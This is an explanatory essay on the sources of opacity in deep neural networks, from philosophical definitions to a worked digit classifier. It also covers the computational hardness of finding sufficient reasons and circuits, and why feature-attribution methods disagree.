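# Why deep neural networks are opaque: the complexity of the algorithm and the cognitive limits of its human interpreters

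## What does it mean to call a neural network opaque, and what are the two sources?

In the philosophy of computing, a process is opaque when people cannot know or understand its workings well enough to say why it gave its output. Writers on artificial intelligence apply the word mostly to deep neural networks, the programs behind today's image recognition, translation and chatbots. Even if a company publishes every number and line of code in such a network, its own engineers may be unable to say why it flagged one X-ray and not another.

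The most cited definition of opacity comes from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, who had computer simulations in mind. The sociologist Jenna Burrell extended the discussion to machine learning in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). Juan M. Durán's *Beyond Transparency* (2026) gives two readings of opacity that amount to two sources for it. One is algorithmic complexity, meaning the number of elements in a network and the ways they interact. (This is distinct from Kolmogorov complexity, a measure from information theory that sometimes goes by the same name.) An element is any part of the computation that could affect an output: a function, a variable, an input feature, a training example, or a parameter, which is a number set during training. The other source is cognitive limits, the bounds on human memory, speed and reasoning that restrict what a person can understand about a network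 even with full access to it.

### A network that reads digits

Burrell's example is a network that recognises handwritten digits. It has 64 inputs, 25 hidden units and 10 outputs, which is tiny by current standards, and a reader can follow every step of its computation.

A unit is a place that holds one number. Each of the 64 input units holds the darkness of one pixel in the image. Each of the 10 output units holds the network's score, between 0 and 1, for one digit from 0 to 9. The 25 units between them are called "hidden" only because they are neither input nor output, and anyone who runs the network can print their values.

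Every input unit connects to every hidden unit, and every hidden unit to every output unit. Each connection has a weight, a number that fixes how strongly, and in which direction, the value at one end pushes the value at the other. To find the value of a hidden unit, the program multiplies each pixel by the weight on its connection, adds up the 64 products, adds one more number (the unit's bias) and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. *Neural Networks Learning* (2018), a worked solution to an exercise from Andrew Ng's online machine-learning course, does the squeezing with the logistic function. In symbols, hidden unit $j$ has the value

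$$h_j = g\Big(b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{64} w_{ji}\,x_i\Big), \qquad g(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $x_i$ is a pixel, $w_{ji}$ a weight and $b_j$ the bias. Take a unit with only three inputs, of values 0.9, 0.2 and 0, with weights of 2, −1 and 4 and a bias of −1. The total is 1.8 − 0.2 + 0 − 1 = 0.6, which the logistic function turns into about 0.65. The largest of the three weights contributed nothing, because its pixel was blank.

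The network then repeats the same operation on the 25 hidden values instead of the pixels, which produces the 10 scores. The highest score gives the answer. Computer scientists call the whole process from image to answer the forward pass. Burrell's network has one hidden layer, while a deep network has many, each working on the values from the layer before it.

Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Michael Nielsen's chapter *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits* explains why with the example of a programmer writing rules to recognize digits. The programmer might define a 9 as a loop with a stroke below it to the right, but people write in so many ways that the rules soon need too many exceptions. So the designer collects examples with known answers and uses a procedure to find weights that fit them.

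The course exercise uses 5,000 images of 20 by 20 pixels, so its network has 400 inputs, compared with 64 in Burrell's, but the same number of hidden units and outputs. The weights start as random numbers between −0.12 and 0.12, because hidden units that started with identical weights would keep computing the same thing. A forward pass on each image produces ten scores, and a cost function measures how far they are from the correct values, which are 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine. A score of 0.9 for the correct digit adds about 0.1 to the cost of that image, while a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3.

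The program then uses backpropagation to divide the error among the weights. An output unit's error is its score minus the right value. For example, if the image shows a 4 and the unit for 9 scores 0.6, that unit's error is 0.6. A hidden unit has no right value, so the program adds up the ten output errors, each multiplied by the weight that joins the hidden unit to that output, and multiplies the sum by the slope of the logistic function at the hidden unit. Multiplying a unit's error by the value that arrived along one of its connections gives the rate at which the cost would rise if that connection's weight increased slightly. An optimiser averages these rates over all the images, adjusts the weights to lower the cost, and starts another round. In *Machine Learning Online Class*, a published run of the same exercise, the cost falls from 3.42 in the first round to 0.47 in the fiftieth, and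 the finished network identifies the right digit in 95.36% of the images. These are the images it was trained on, so its accuracy on new handwriting would probably be lower.

No step in this procedure assigns a particular function to a hidden unit. The final value of each weight depends on the errors at all ten outputs, over 5,000 images, and on the values of the other weights in every round. The published run also draws each hidden unit's incoming weights as a small picture, to try to show what feature the unit captures. Burrell discusses pictures of this kind and does not find loops or strokes in them. The network does not split its task into parts that a person would recognise, such as spotting a horizontal bar or a closed oval.

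The network is opaque even though its arithmetic can be checked. Before training, the same script compares its backpropagation with an independent estimate, made by nudging each parameter of a small test network and measuring the change in the cost function. The two agree to within about three parts in a hundred billion. An engineer can therefore have excellent evidence that the procedure computes what it should without knowing why the network classified a particular smudge as a 7.

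### Opaque to whom, and about what?

Humphreys developed his definition while disputing a claim by two other philosophers, Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, that computer simulations raise few new philosophical problems, if any. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) replied that simulations mean people are no longer at the centre of how we gain knowledge, because scientists now depend on calculations that no scientist can go through and justify step by step.

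On his definition, a process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t exactly when X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at t. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. A calculation that a student cannot follow this year but may follow next year is opaque to her now, but not essentially opaque. A simulation with more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime is essentially opaque to humans.

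By this definition, a process is opaque relative to a particular agent, and it is enough that the agent doesn't know one relevant element. The definition therefore depends heavily on what counts as relevant, and Humphreys offers no general test for this. He says in a footnote that it depends on the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, for example, one reader may consider a step part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to state.

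Whether the digit network is opaque depends on what counts as knowing its relevant elements. Somebody with a printout of the weights, a calculator and enough time can know every number in the network and carry out every multiplication. If the relevant elements are just the weights, the biases and the pixels, the network is not opaque to this person. But if knowing them includes knowing which ones made the difference for the image at hand, the printout does not settle whether the network is opaque to them. People who call neural networks opaque usually mean something like this second sense. According to Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Claus Beisbart counts a process as opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Humphreys comes close to this view with an example borrowed from the physicist Steven Weinberg.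 A good enough computer could follow every molecule in a glass of water, but nobody could pick out the turbulence or the temperature in the resulting mountain of tape.

Calling a network opaque also leaves unclear what knowledge is missing. We may not know how the network operates, for example how 25 hidden values combine into a high score for 7, or we may not know what it has learned to detect in the world, such as the trait of handwriting that makes a given hidden unit's value rise. Greif, a philosopher of computing in Warsaw, takes this distinction from Florian Boge and points out that either kind of ignorance can occur without the other. Everyone may be able to interpret the predictions of a model whose inner workings are unintelligible, and someone who understands those workings may still not know what they represent. The two-source account concerns the inner workings and how their elements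 lead to an output.

### What full disclosure leaves behind

Burrell's article distinguishes three kinds of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a firm or state keeps its algorithm to itself to protect a trade advantage or for some other purpose. The second is technical illiteracy, since reading code is a specialist skill that most people affected by an algorithm lack. The third is a mismatch between the high-dimensional mathematical optimisation used in machine learning and the way people reason, which is on a human scale and relies on the meanings they attach to things.

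Suppose the owner of the digit network publishes the weights, the code, the training images and a log of every round of training, and all the readers are experts in machine learning. Secrecy and technical illiteracy would no longer be obstacles, but the mismatch between high-dimensional optimization and human reasoning would remain. "High-dimensional" refers to how many quantities can vary at once. An image of 64 pixels is a point in a space with 64 axes, and training searches a far larger space with one axis for each parameter. The search keeps whatever combination of parameters lowers the loss, whether or not that combination corresponds to anything with a name. A person who explains why a figure is a 9 mentions a loop and a stroke, which are named features that each make sense on their own.

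Burrell's suggested remedies also depend on the kind of opacity. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) list them as regulation and audits, more transparent alternatives such as open-source code, education for the public and for those who write consequential programs, and simplification of the model by removing features that don't affect the classification. Audits and open code address secrecy, education addresses illiteracy, and only simplification addresses the mismatch. Durán and Jongsma have little faith in simplification. They hold that people cannot survey the code and functioning of such a system, and that auditing it at the higher level of the algorithm's functions only moves the problem up a level. Simplification also requires somebody to know already which features matter, and in a network where a pixel's effect depends on many other pixels, that knowledge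 is a large part of what people lack when the network is opaque.

### Durán's two interpretations

Durán's 2026 chapter gives two interpretations of opacity, one based on the algorithm and the other on its users. On the first, an algorithm is opaque because it involves many complex elements, such as functions, variables, decisions and data, at every stage from specification and coding to execution and maintenance. As a result, people can usually say little about how the algorithm clusters its data, what criteria it uses to form categories, or why it behaves as it does. This is what people mean by a "black box". On the second, an algorithm is opaque because human capacities are limited, so no person or group can know which functions, variables, decisions or data are relevant to a given output.

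Durán asks when a scientist has good reason to believe an algorithm's output, and for that question he can treat the two sources of opacity alike. He argues that in either case the user lacks justification, meaning that nothing supports a claim that the belief was properly formed. (His own answer, computational reliabilism, bases justification on the algorithm's reliability rather than its inner workings.) But someone who wants to know why networks are opaque, or whether they must remain so, has to distinguish the two sources. A simpler network might remove opacity that comes from the algorithm's complexity, while better tools for interpretation might remove opacity that comes from the reader's limits without changing the network.

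This pair is easy to confuse with one that Durán and Jongsma drew five years earlier, between methodological and epistemological opacity. Methodological opacity comes from the way people build software. Modules contain many lines of code and call one another, and members of one team write in different styles. Programmers also practise information hiding, which means keeping the details of one layer from those who work on the next. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a program that displays the results of a blood test. The designer of the display doesn't need to know whether the machine stores the haemoglobin value as an integer or as an entry in an array, so the system hides that detail without neglecting it. A system is epistemologically opaque when nobody can ground its reliability, so that researchers, physicians and patients have no reason to trust its results.

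Methodological opacity and algorithmic complexity overlap. Durán's first interpretation mentions coding and maintenance, and he and Jongsma cite Burrell on scale and complexity when they introduce the methodological kind. But the digit network shows the difference quite well. The whole program fits on a few pages. It involves some information hiding, since it uses a standard library for matrix multiplication and doesn't show how the machine stores a fraction. A programmer could read the library's code and still not learn why the image counted as a 7. Information hiding conceals things that somebody wrote down and could look up again, whereas the reason a trained network gave a certain output is not in the source code at any layer, because no programmer put it there.

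### Where complexity ends and human limits begin

The border between the two sources is unclear. Durán places the inability to know which elements are relevant to an output under human limits, but those elements are the same functions, variables, decisions and data that he places under complexity. He also places *why the algorithm behaves as it does* under complexity, though this is hard to distinguish from the question of which elements drove its behaviour.

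Others separate the two sources differently. Greif observes that as a model becomes more complex, it becomes less mathematically tractable, and its operations become harder, or in practice impossible, to discern. On this view, people fail to pick out what matters because the model is complex, and reducing the complexity or giving it a meaningful structure makes the algorithm more transparent. But Greif also insists that essential opacity, in Humphreys's sense, depends on the constraints under which a particular kind of agent works and is not firmly grounded in the process alone. Durán credits the human-limits reading to Humphreys and cites page 649, but Humphreys's paper ends at page 626. In that paper, Humphreys describes both the computations and the people, writing that most simulations involve computations "so fast and so complex" that no human or group can in practice reproduce or understand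 them. Durán and Jongsma also combine the two, writing in a single sentence that people store little, calculate slowly and make mistakes, and that algorithms are extremely complex.

Durán and Jongsma propose a test that shows why it is difficult to sort opacity by source. They say that if a running algorithm is epistemically opaque and is stopped at an arbitrary moment, people cannot account for its state before or at that moment, or predict any later state. Suppose the digit network is stopped just after it has computed its hidden layer. Its present state is 25 numbers, which anyone can print. Computing the next state takes ten sums, which a patient person can do on paper. The earlier state cannot be recovered from those 25 numbers alone, even by a reader with perfect memory and unlimited speed, because many different images produce the same numbers. So for a small network, two parts of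 the test are easy, and the third fails for a mathematical reason unrelated to human weakness. In a very large network, the two easy parts become hopeless as well, and there it does seem natural to blame the reader's slowness, the network's size, or both.

Humphreys gives an example that is hard to attribute to either the algorithm's complexity or human cognitive limits. He says that if mathematicians found an exact solution for a model that scientists can now handle only by brute calculation, the link between the model and its application would no longer be opaque. The method of getting from the model to the result would have changed, but the model and human cognitive abilities would be the same.

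The unit with three inputs shows the same difficulty on a small scale. Its largest weight had no effect on one image, but would have dominated on another in which the pixel it applies to was dark. A reader who could take in all of a network's numbers at a glance would still have to work out, for each image, which of them made the difference. A better memory would not change the amount of work this takes, which depends on the network and on what "made the difference" means.

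## How many elements take part in one output, and how hard is it to find those that matter?

The network that reads digits is small enough for a person to count its parameters. Each of its 64 input units connects to all 25 hidden units, giving 1,600 weights, and each hidden unit connects to all 10 output units, giving another 250. With one bias for each of the 35 hidden and output units, the network has 1,885 parameters. To run it on one image by hand, a person would do 1,850 multiplications and 1,850 additions and apply the logistic function 35 times. At one operation a second, the multiplications and additions would take just over an hour.

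The number of parameters is a poor guide to how much they interact. Each of the 64 pixels can affect the score for 7 through any of the 25 hidden units, so there are 64 × 25 = 1,600 routes from the pixels to that score. If the network had ten hidden layers of 25 units instead of one, it would have 7,735 parameters, about four times as many. But a route could then pass through any of 25 units at each layer, so there would be 64 × 25¹⁰ routes, or about six quadrillion.

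Current language models are far larger. A model with a trillion parameters might use only 50 billion of them on any one token (a word or a piece of a word), because each token passes through only some of the model's parts. If each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, one token needs about 100 billion operations. A person doing one operation a second would need about 3,200 years for one token and about 1.6 million years for an answer of 500 tokens. These figures leave out the work of comparing each token with those before it.

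Training examples are elements too, and tracing their influence by hand is hopeless even for a small network. The course exercise described earlier ran 5,000 images through a network with 10,250 weights in each of fifty rounds. The forward passes alone, without the weight adjustments, require about 5 billion operations, which would take a person more than 160 years at one operation per second.

A person can't follow this many steps, but a computer does the arithmetic quickly and can save every intermediate number. It might therefore be able to pick out a short list of the elements that made the difference. Whether it can depends on how the elements combine.

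### On/off patterns

Many networks use a rectifier, or ReLU, in their hidden units, which is simpler than the logistic function. It leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative total with zero. A unit is on when its total is positive and off otherwise. If the digit network's 25 hidden units were rectifiers, they could form at most 2²⁵ on/off patterns, or about 33.5 million.

These patterns matter because the network is linear for all the images that share one. Write $A(x)$ for the set of hidden units that are on for image $x$, $v_{kj}$ for the weight from hidden unit $j$ to output $k$, and $c_k$ for that output's bias. The total at output $k$, before the final squeeze, is

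$$s_k(x) = c_k + \sum_{j \in A(x)} v_{kj}\Big(b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{64} w_{ji}\,x_i\Big)$$

As long as $A(x)$ stays the same, each pixel has a single coefficient, the sum of $v_{kj}w_{ji}$ over the units that are on. A program could print these 64 coefficients for one image, and a person could read them. But if a few pixels darken, a hidden unit may switch on, and since every pixel connects to that unit, every coefficient may change. Describing the whole network this way might require a separate list for each of 33.5 million patterns.

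Networks may use far fewer patterns than they could. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied networks with random weights, like those at the start of training. They proved that the average number of patterns in a given region of input space has an upper limit that does not depend on depth, whereas the maximum number grows exponentially with depth. For a network with $N$ rectifiers and a much smaller number $n$ of inputs, they estimate that the total averages at most about $N^n/n!$.

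They also counted patterns during training. In a network with 96 rectifiers in three layers, trained on images of handwritten digits, a straight line through the space of images crossed about 96 patterns. They then trained a network of the same size to memorise random points in a plane, a task where extra patterns would help. The number of patterns stayed within a small multiple of the predicted 96²/2 = 4,608, although 96 on/off switches can be set in about 8 × 10²⁸ ways.

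A computer can list the 4,608 patterns of the two-input network, but images have many more inputs. Hanin and Rolnick counted patterns only along lines and planes, and their limit does not reduce the number of possible patterns when a network has at least as many inputs as rectifiers. The digit network has 64 inputs and 25 rectifiers, so with random weights its hidden totals can vary independently and all 33.5 million patterns occur somewhere, though some may need pixel values that no real image has. For a network with a million rectifiers and images of 784 pixels, the estimate $N^n/n!$ has more than 2,700 digits. That is far below the number of conceivable patterns, which has about 301,000 digits, but still too many to list.

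### Why single pixels are not enough

Changing one input at a time to see whether the output changes can fail to show which inputs mattered. A small example is a function of three yes/no inputs, which *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) draws both as a circuit of logic gates and as a network of rectifiers. Its output is 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, or if $x_3$ is 0.

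For the input (1, 1, 0), the output is 1. This output is guaranteed by $x_3 = 0$ alone, and also by $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$ together. Changing any one of the three values therefore leaves the output at 1, so testing them one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. Finding out which values guarantee the output requires testing sets of values.

The 64 pixels of the digit network have 2⁶⁴ subsets. A computer that tested a billion subsets a second would need about 585 years to get through them, even if each test took a single step. Suppose each pixel is black or white and we want to know whether ten of them fix the network's answer whatever the other 54 are. The obvious test is to run the network on all 2⁵⁴ ways of filling in the rest, which takes about 208 days at a billion runs a second. Testing every subset this way takes 3⁶⁴ runs, since each pixel is either held fixed, free and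 black, or free and white. At the same speed, those runs would take about 109 trillion years.

A sensible program would take shortcuts. If a set of pixels is enough to determine the answer, so is any larger set that contains it, and one counterexample rules out a set along with all its subsets. These shortcuts can remove most of the work in a particular case. Computational complexity, the mathematical study of how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size, concerns whether some shortcut works in every case.

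### What NP-hardness means

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. If the time grows as $n^3$, doubling $n$ multiplies the time by eight. If it grows as $2^n$, increasing $n$ by just one doubles the time.

The class NP contains yes/no problems for which a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether flipping at most five pixels of an image can change a network's answer. If it can, the altered image is the evidence, and one run of the network confirms it. Finding that image may be much harder than checking it. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called NP-complete.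 Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for any NP-hard problem, but this conjecture, written P ≠ NP, has not been proved. The hardness results below therefore show that a fast general method is very unlikely, but they do not prove that it is impossible.

One can prove that a new problem is hard by showing how to rewrite a known hard problem as an instance of it. This works for neural networks because rectifiers can compute logical operations. A rectifier with one weight of −1 and a bias of 1 turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so it computes NOT. One with three weights of 1 and a bias of −2 outputs 1 only if all three inputs are 1, so it computes AND. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves that a program can convert any circuit of logic gates into an equivalent network in polynomial time.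 Checking whether a network outputs 0 for every input may therefore require finding out whether a complicated logical formula has any solution, which is a standard hard problem.

The time in these results is a computer's time, so the growth does not come from any human limit.

### The smallest change and the smallest sufficient reason

Barceló and colleagues consider models with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output, and define two problems that correspond to ordinary requests for an explanation. In the first, *minimum change required*, we are given a model, an input $x$ and a number $k$, and the task is to decide whether some input that differs from $x$ in at most $k$ places gets a different output. In the second, *minimum sufficient reason*, we are given the same three things, and the task is to decide whether there is a set of at most $k$ of the values in $x$ such that every input sharing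 those values gets the same output as $x$.

Barceló and colleagues compare three classes of model. Linear models compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. Free binary decision diagrams are flowcharts of yes/no questions about the inputs in which no question appears twice on the same path. Decision trees are a special case of these diagrams. The multilayer networks have rectifiers in their hidden layers. The table gives the results for these two problems and two related ones.

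| Question | Linear models | Decision diagrams | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most $k$ changes to $x$ alter the output? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do some $k$ or fewer values in $x$ suffice for the output? | polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this particular set of values suffice? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
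| How many inputs sharing these values get output 1? | #P-complete | polynomial time | #P-complete |

A coNP problem has easily checked evidence for a "no" answer, whereas an NP problem has it for a "yes". Here the evidence is an input that shares the chosen values but gets a different output. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones because, as far as anyone knows, they would take more than polynomial time even on a computer that could answer any NP question in one step. The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems.

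The inputs that matter are easy to find in a linear model because the inputs have a fixed ranking. Suppose a model has weights of 3, −2 and 1, no bias, and an output of 1 whenever the total is at least zero. For the input (1, 0, 1), the total is 4, and flipping the three inputs would lower it by 3, 2 and 1. Flipping the first leaves 1, and flipping the first two leaves −1, so at least two flips are needed to change the output. The same ranking gives a smallest sufficient reason. If the first input stays at 1, the total is at least 1 whatever the other inputs are, so the first input alone is enough to guarantee the output. The inputs of a multilayer network have no single ranking, because the effect of a flip depends on which hidden units are on, and that depends on the other flips.

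Barceló and colleagues propose calling one class of models more interpretable than another if such questions are easier to answer for the first. By this standard, linear models and decision diagrams are more interpretable than multilayer networks on the first three questions, which agrees with what practitioners already believed. Surprisingly, the second row shows that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, a standard example of models that people can read.

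The difficulty of finding the *smallest* reason is therefore unlikely to be what makes a model opaque. Someone who follows a decision tree from its root to an answer already has a sufficient reason, which consists of the values the tree tested. They can then try dropping each value in turn, checking whether the rest still suffice, until no more can be removed. The result may not be the shortest reason, but it contains nothing superfluous, and each check takes polynomial time. A multilayer network has no such path, so the reader has to start with all the pixels, and each check is coNP-complete. I would therefore put more weight on the third row of the table than the second when explaining opacity.

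*Even-if Explanations* (2024) examines the largest change to an input $x$ that leaves the output the same. Deciding whether some input differs from $x$ in at least $k$ places and still gets the same output also takes polynomial time for linear models and decision diagrams and is NP-complete for multilayer networks.

Depth makes a limited difference to this difficulty. For networks whose weights have few digits, Barceló and colleagues show that finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with 6. This result uses a finer scale of difficulty and depends on a further unproved assumption. But Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that finding a small sufficient reason is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, such as the digit classifier.

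### Settling for a high probability

A sufficient reason must fix the output whatever values the other inputs take, including combinations that would never occur. It may be enough to find inputs that *usually* fix the output. Wäldchen and colleagues call a set of inputs δ-relevant if, when those inputs keep their values and the others take random ones, the output stays the same with probability at least δ. They study the problem of deciding whether a given function with given input values has a δ-relevant set of at most $k$ inputs.

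This is no easier. For any δ from ½ up to but not including 1, the problem is complete for the class NP^PP, which lies beyond NP as far as anyone knows. The difficulty comes partly from the number of candidate sets and partly from calculating the exact probability for each one.

Fixing more inputs can also make an output less likely. In the three-input function, for the input (1, 1, 1), holding $x_1$ fixed keeps the output at 1 with probability ¾. Holding $x_3$ fixed as well lowers the probability to ½, because $x_3 = 1$ counts against that output. A search that drops inputs one by one may therefore stop too early, before it reaches a smaller set that would do. For this reason, *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) distinguishes sets that contain no smaller relevant set from locally minimal sets, where no single input can be removed without making the set irrelevant.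 For decision trees and several other simple classifiers, a program can find a locally minimal set in polynomial time, while the paper's method for the stricter kind needs a solver for NP problems.

Estimating the probability for a given set, rather than computing it exactly, removes one part of the difficulty. One can run the network on random fillings of the other inputs, and with 10,000 of them the standard error is at most half a percentage point, however many inputs there are. Wäldchen and colleagues allow for such estimates by ignoring sets whose probability falls just short of δ. Even so, they prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, where $d$ is the number of inputs and α is any positive number. This rules out even a very weak guarantee. With a million inputs and α = 0.1, the factor is about 250,000,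 so a method could return the entire image when four pixels were enough and still be within it.

Attribution methods avoid the search by giving each input a score, but they then need some other way to estimate its importance.

### Searching inside the network

The same problem arises for hidden units. Researchers who try to reverse-engineer networks look for circuits, small parts of a network that they claim carry out an identifiable piece of its computation. Adolfi and colleagues turn several versions of this search into exact problems. Each starts from a network and a limit on the number of units:

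- Sufficient circuit: for an input $x$, find a set of units within the limit that gives the same output as the whole network when the other units are removed.
- Circuit ablation: for an input $x$, find a set within the limit whose removal changes the output.
- Circuit patching: for an input $y$ and a collection of other inputs, find a set within the limit such that, if these units take the values they have on $y$ and the rest take their values on any input in the collection, the output is the one for $y$.
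- Necessary circuit: find a set within the limit that shares at least one unit with every sufficient circuit.

The first three are NP-complete, and the fourth is NP-hard. If a sufficient circuit has to match the network on every possible input instead of one, the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of approximation, such as a polynomial-time method that always comes within a fixed number of units of the smallest sufficient circuit. The problems remain hard even when the network is shallow.

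Some problems are easier. One is to find the units that respond above a threshold to every input in one collection and below it to every input in another. Another is to find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one known unit whose removal breaks it. A researcher can find one by removing units one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. This takes at most one run per unit, but the remaining circuit may contain many units that do nothing useful.

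Adolfi and colleagues argue that a well-known automated method, which tests components one at a time and removes those with little effect, is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones in general. They think this helps explain why such methods give inconsistent results and find circuits that fail on new inputs. This is plausible, but heuristics can also fail on easy problems, so these failures are weak evidence that hardness is the cause. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. The hardness theorems limit what such guarantees can cover, because unless P = NP, any method that always finds the smallest sufficient circuit must take more than polynomial time on some networks.

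### Worst cases and real networks

All these theorems concern the worst case. They imply that any fast method will fail on some networks. The networks in the proofs encode puzzles about graphs or logic, so a network trained on handwriting may be much easier to analyse. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for features that better predict how hard a model is to interpret in practice.

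The theorems describe how the work grows with the size of the network, so they also don't prove that any particular network is hard to analyze. The digit network has only 25 hidden units, which form 2²⁵ possible sets. At a billion runs a second, a computer could test all of them on one image in about a thirtieth of a second and find the smallest sufficient circuit. With 100 hidden units, the same search would take about 40 trillion years. Exhaustive search is useless for large networks, but a better method might still work on the ones people train in practice.

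Adolfi and colleagues point out that NP-complete circuit problems can be translated efficiently into SAT, the problem of whether a logical formula has a solution, which existing solvers often handle well in practice. This approach does not extend to circuits that must match the network on every input. Researchers can also narrow the search if they already suspect a small group of units. They can then check whether the output survives the removal of any few of them, and the time this takes grows very rapidly only with the size of the group, not with the size of the network.

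Trained networks might also have some structure that makes the general searches easy. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the experimental evidence so far counts against it. Someone would have to describe any such structure before a search method could rely on it.

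## Why do methods that name the driving elements disagree?

Suppose a program has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. When both are 1, how much does $a$ contribute to the output?

One way to score $a$ is to switch it off. The output stays at 1 because $b$ is still on, so $a$ scores 0. Another way is to start with both inputs off and switch on only $a$. The output rises from 0 to 1, so $a$ scores 1. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, gives a third answer. To calculate it, we switch the inputs on one at a time, credit each with the change it makes, and average over every possible order. If $a$ comes first it gets 1, and if it comes second it gets 0, so its average is 0.5. With each method, $b$ gets the same score as $a$.

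None of these scores is a mistake. Removing $a$ shows whether the output needed it, given that $b$ was on. Adding $a$ alone shows whether it would have been enough. The Shapley value divides the credit so that the shares add up to the whole. For $n$ inputs, the share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are on. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With many inputs there are too many subsets to go through, so software samples them.

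Now compare this program with one that outputs 1 only if *both* inputs are 1.

| Method | Score of $a$ in "$a$ or $b$" | Score of $a$ in "$a$ and $b$" |
|---|---|---|
| Switch $a$ off and leave $b$ on | 0 | 1 |
| Switch on $a$ alone | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both Shapley values are 0.5 for each program, although switching off $a$ changes the output of only one. Someone who saw only these scores could not tell which program produced them.

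"Off" also needs a definition. In the digit network, a pixel value of 0 means blank paper, and blank paper inside a loop is evidence that the digit is a 0. Many methods therefore compare the input with a chosen baseline. SHAP, a popular method built on Shapley values, usually takes its baseline from the training data. If $a$ and $b$ are each on in half of the training cases, independently of each other, the average output of "$a$ or $b$" is 0.75. When both are on, the output is 1, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.25 equally and each input scores 0.125.

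Other methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input increases slightly. A network can compute "$a$ or $b$" with one rectifier, as $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - a - b)$. When both inputs are 1, a small change in either doesn't affect the output, so both gradients are 0. Integrated Gradients averages each input's gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input values, then multiplies the average by that input's change from the baseline. If the baseline has both inputs at 0, the gradient for $a$ is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the rest, so $a$ scores 0.5. If the baseline has $a$ at 0 and $b$ at 1, $a$ scores 0.

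Methods can disagree even when the inputs do not interact. The unit described earlier had inputs of 0.9, 0.2 and 0, with weights of 2, −1 and 4. The gradient of its total ranks the third input highest, because a small increase in that input would change the total most. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 1.8, −0.2 and 0, which ranks the third input last in magnitude. The two rankings differ even though a person can hold the whole calculation in mind, so some of the disagreement between methods comes from ambiguity about what it means for an input to "matter".

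### Shared units and layers that compensate

A trained network may represent a feature, such as a curved stroke, as a pattern across many units, and each of those units may also belong to the patterns for other features. Interpretability researchers call this superposition when a layer represents more features than it has units.

For example, two units can represent three features. If the first feature sets the units to (1, 0), the second to (−0.5, 0.87) and the third to (−0.5, −0.87), the three patterns point in directions 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each unit's value by the matching number in that feature's pattern, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. If only one feature is present, it reads as 1 and the other two read as 0. If two are present, each reads as only 0.5, so the scheme works best when features rarely occur together.

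Removing the first of these units erases the first feature and lowers the reading for each of the others from 1 to about 0.75. The unit's importance therefore depends on which feature is present, so no single score describes what the unit does. A separate line of research is concerned with separating the features again.

Scores for whole layers have another problem, because the rest of the network may change its behavior when a layer is removed. A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, while MLP layers, which are much like the hidden layer of the digit network, work on one token at a time. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured the importance of each layer in a model with 7 billion parameters, using prompts that asked for facts, such as the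 sport that Honus Wagner played.

McGrath and colleagues measured a layer's effect in two ways. The first uses the model's own final step to convert the layer's contribution directly into a score for the model's preferred next word. The second, ablation, replaces the layer's output with what it produces on a different prompt and records how far the final score falls. For most prompts and layers, ablation showed a smaller effect than the direct measure, although it should show at least as large an effect because it removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The two measures correlated poorly except in the last layers.

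This happened because later layers changed their outputs. In the examples they show, removing an attention layer makes attention layer 20 contribute much more than it does in the intact model. Some later MLP layers, which normally push the score down, also push it down less. Suppose the removed layer had contributed 2 points and the later layers made up 1.5 of them. Ablation would put the layer's contribution at 0.5 points, while the direct measure would put it at 2. The compensation is usually partial, and on average the score still falls. It occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to produce such compensation.

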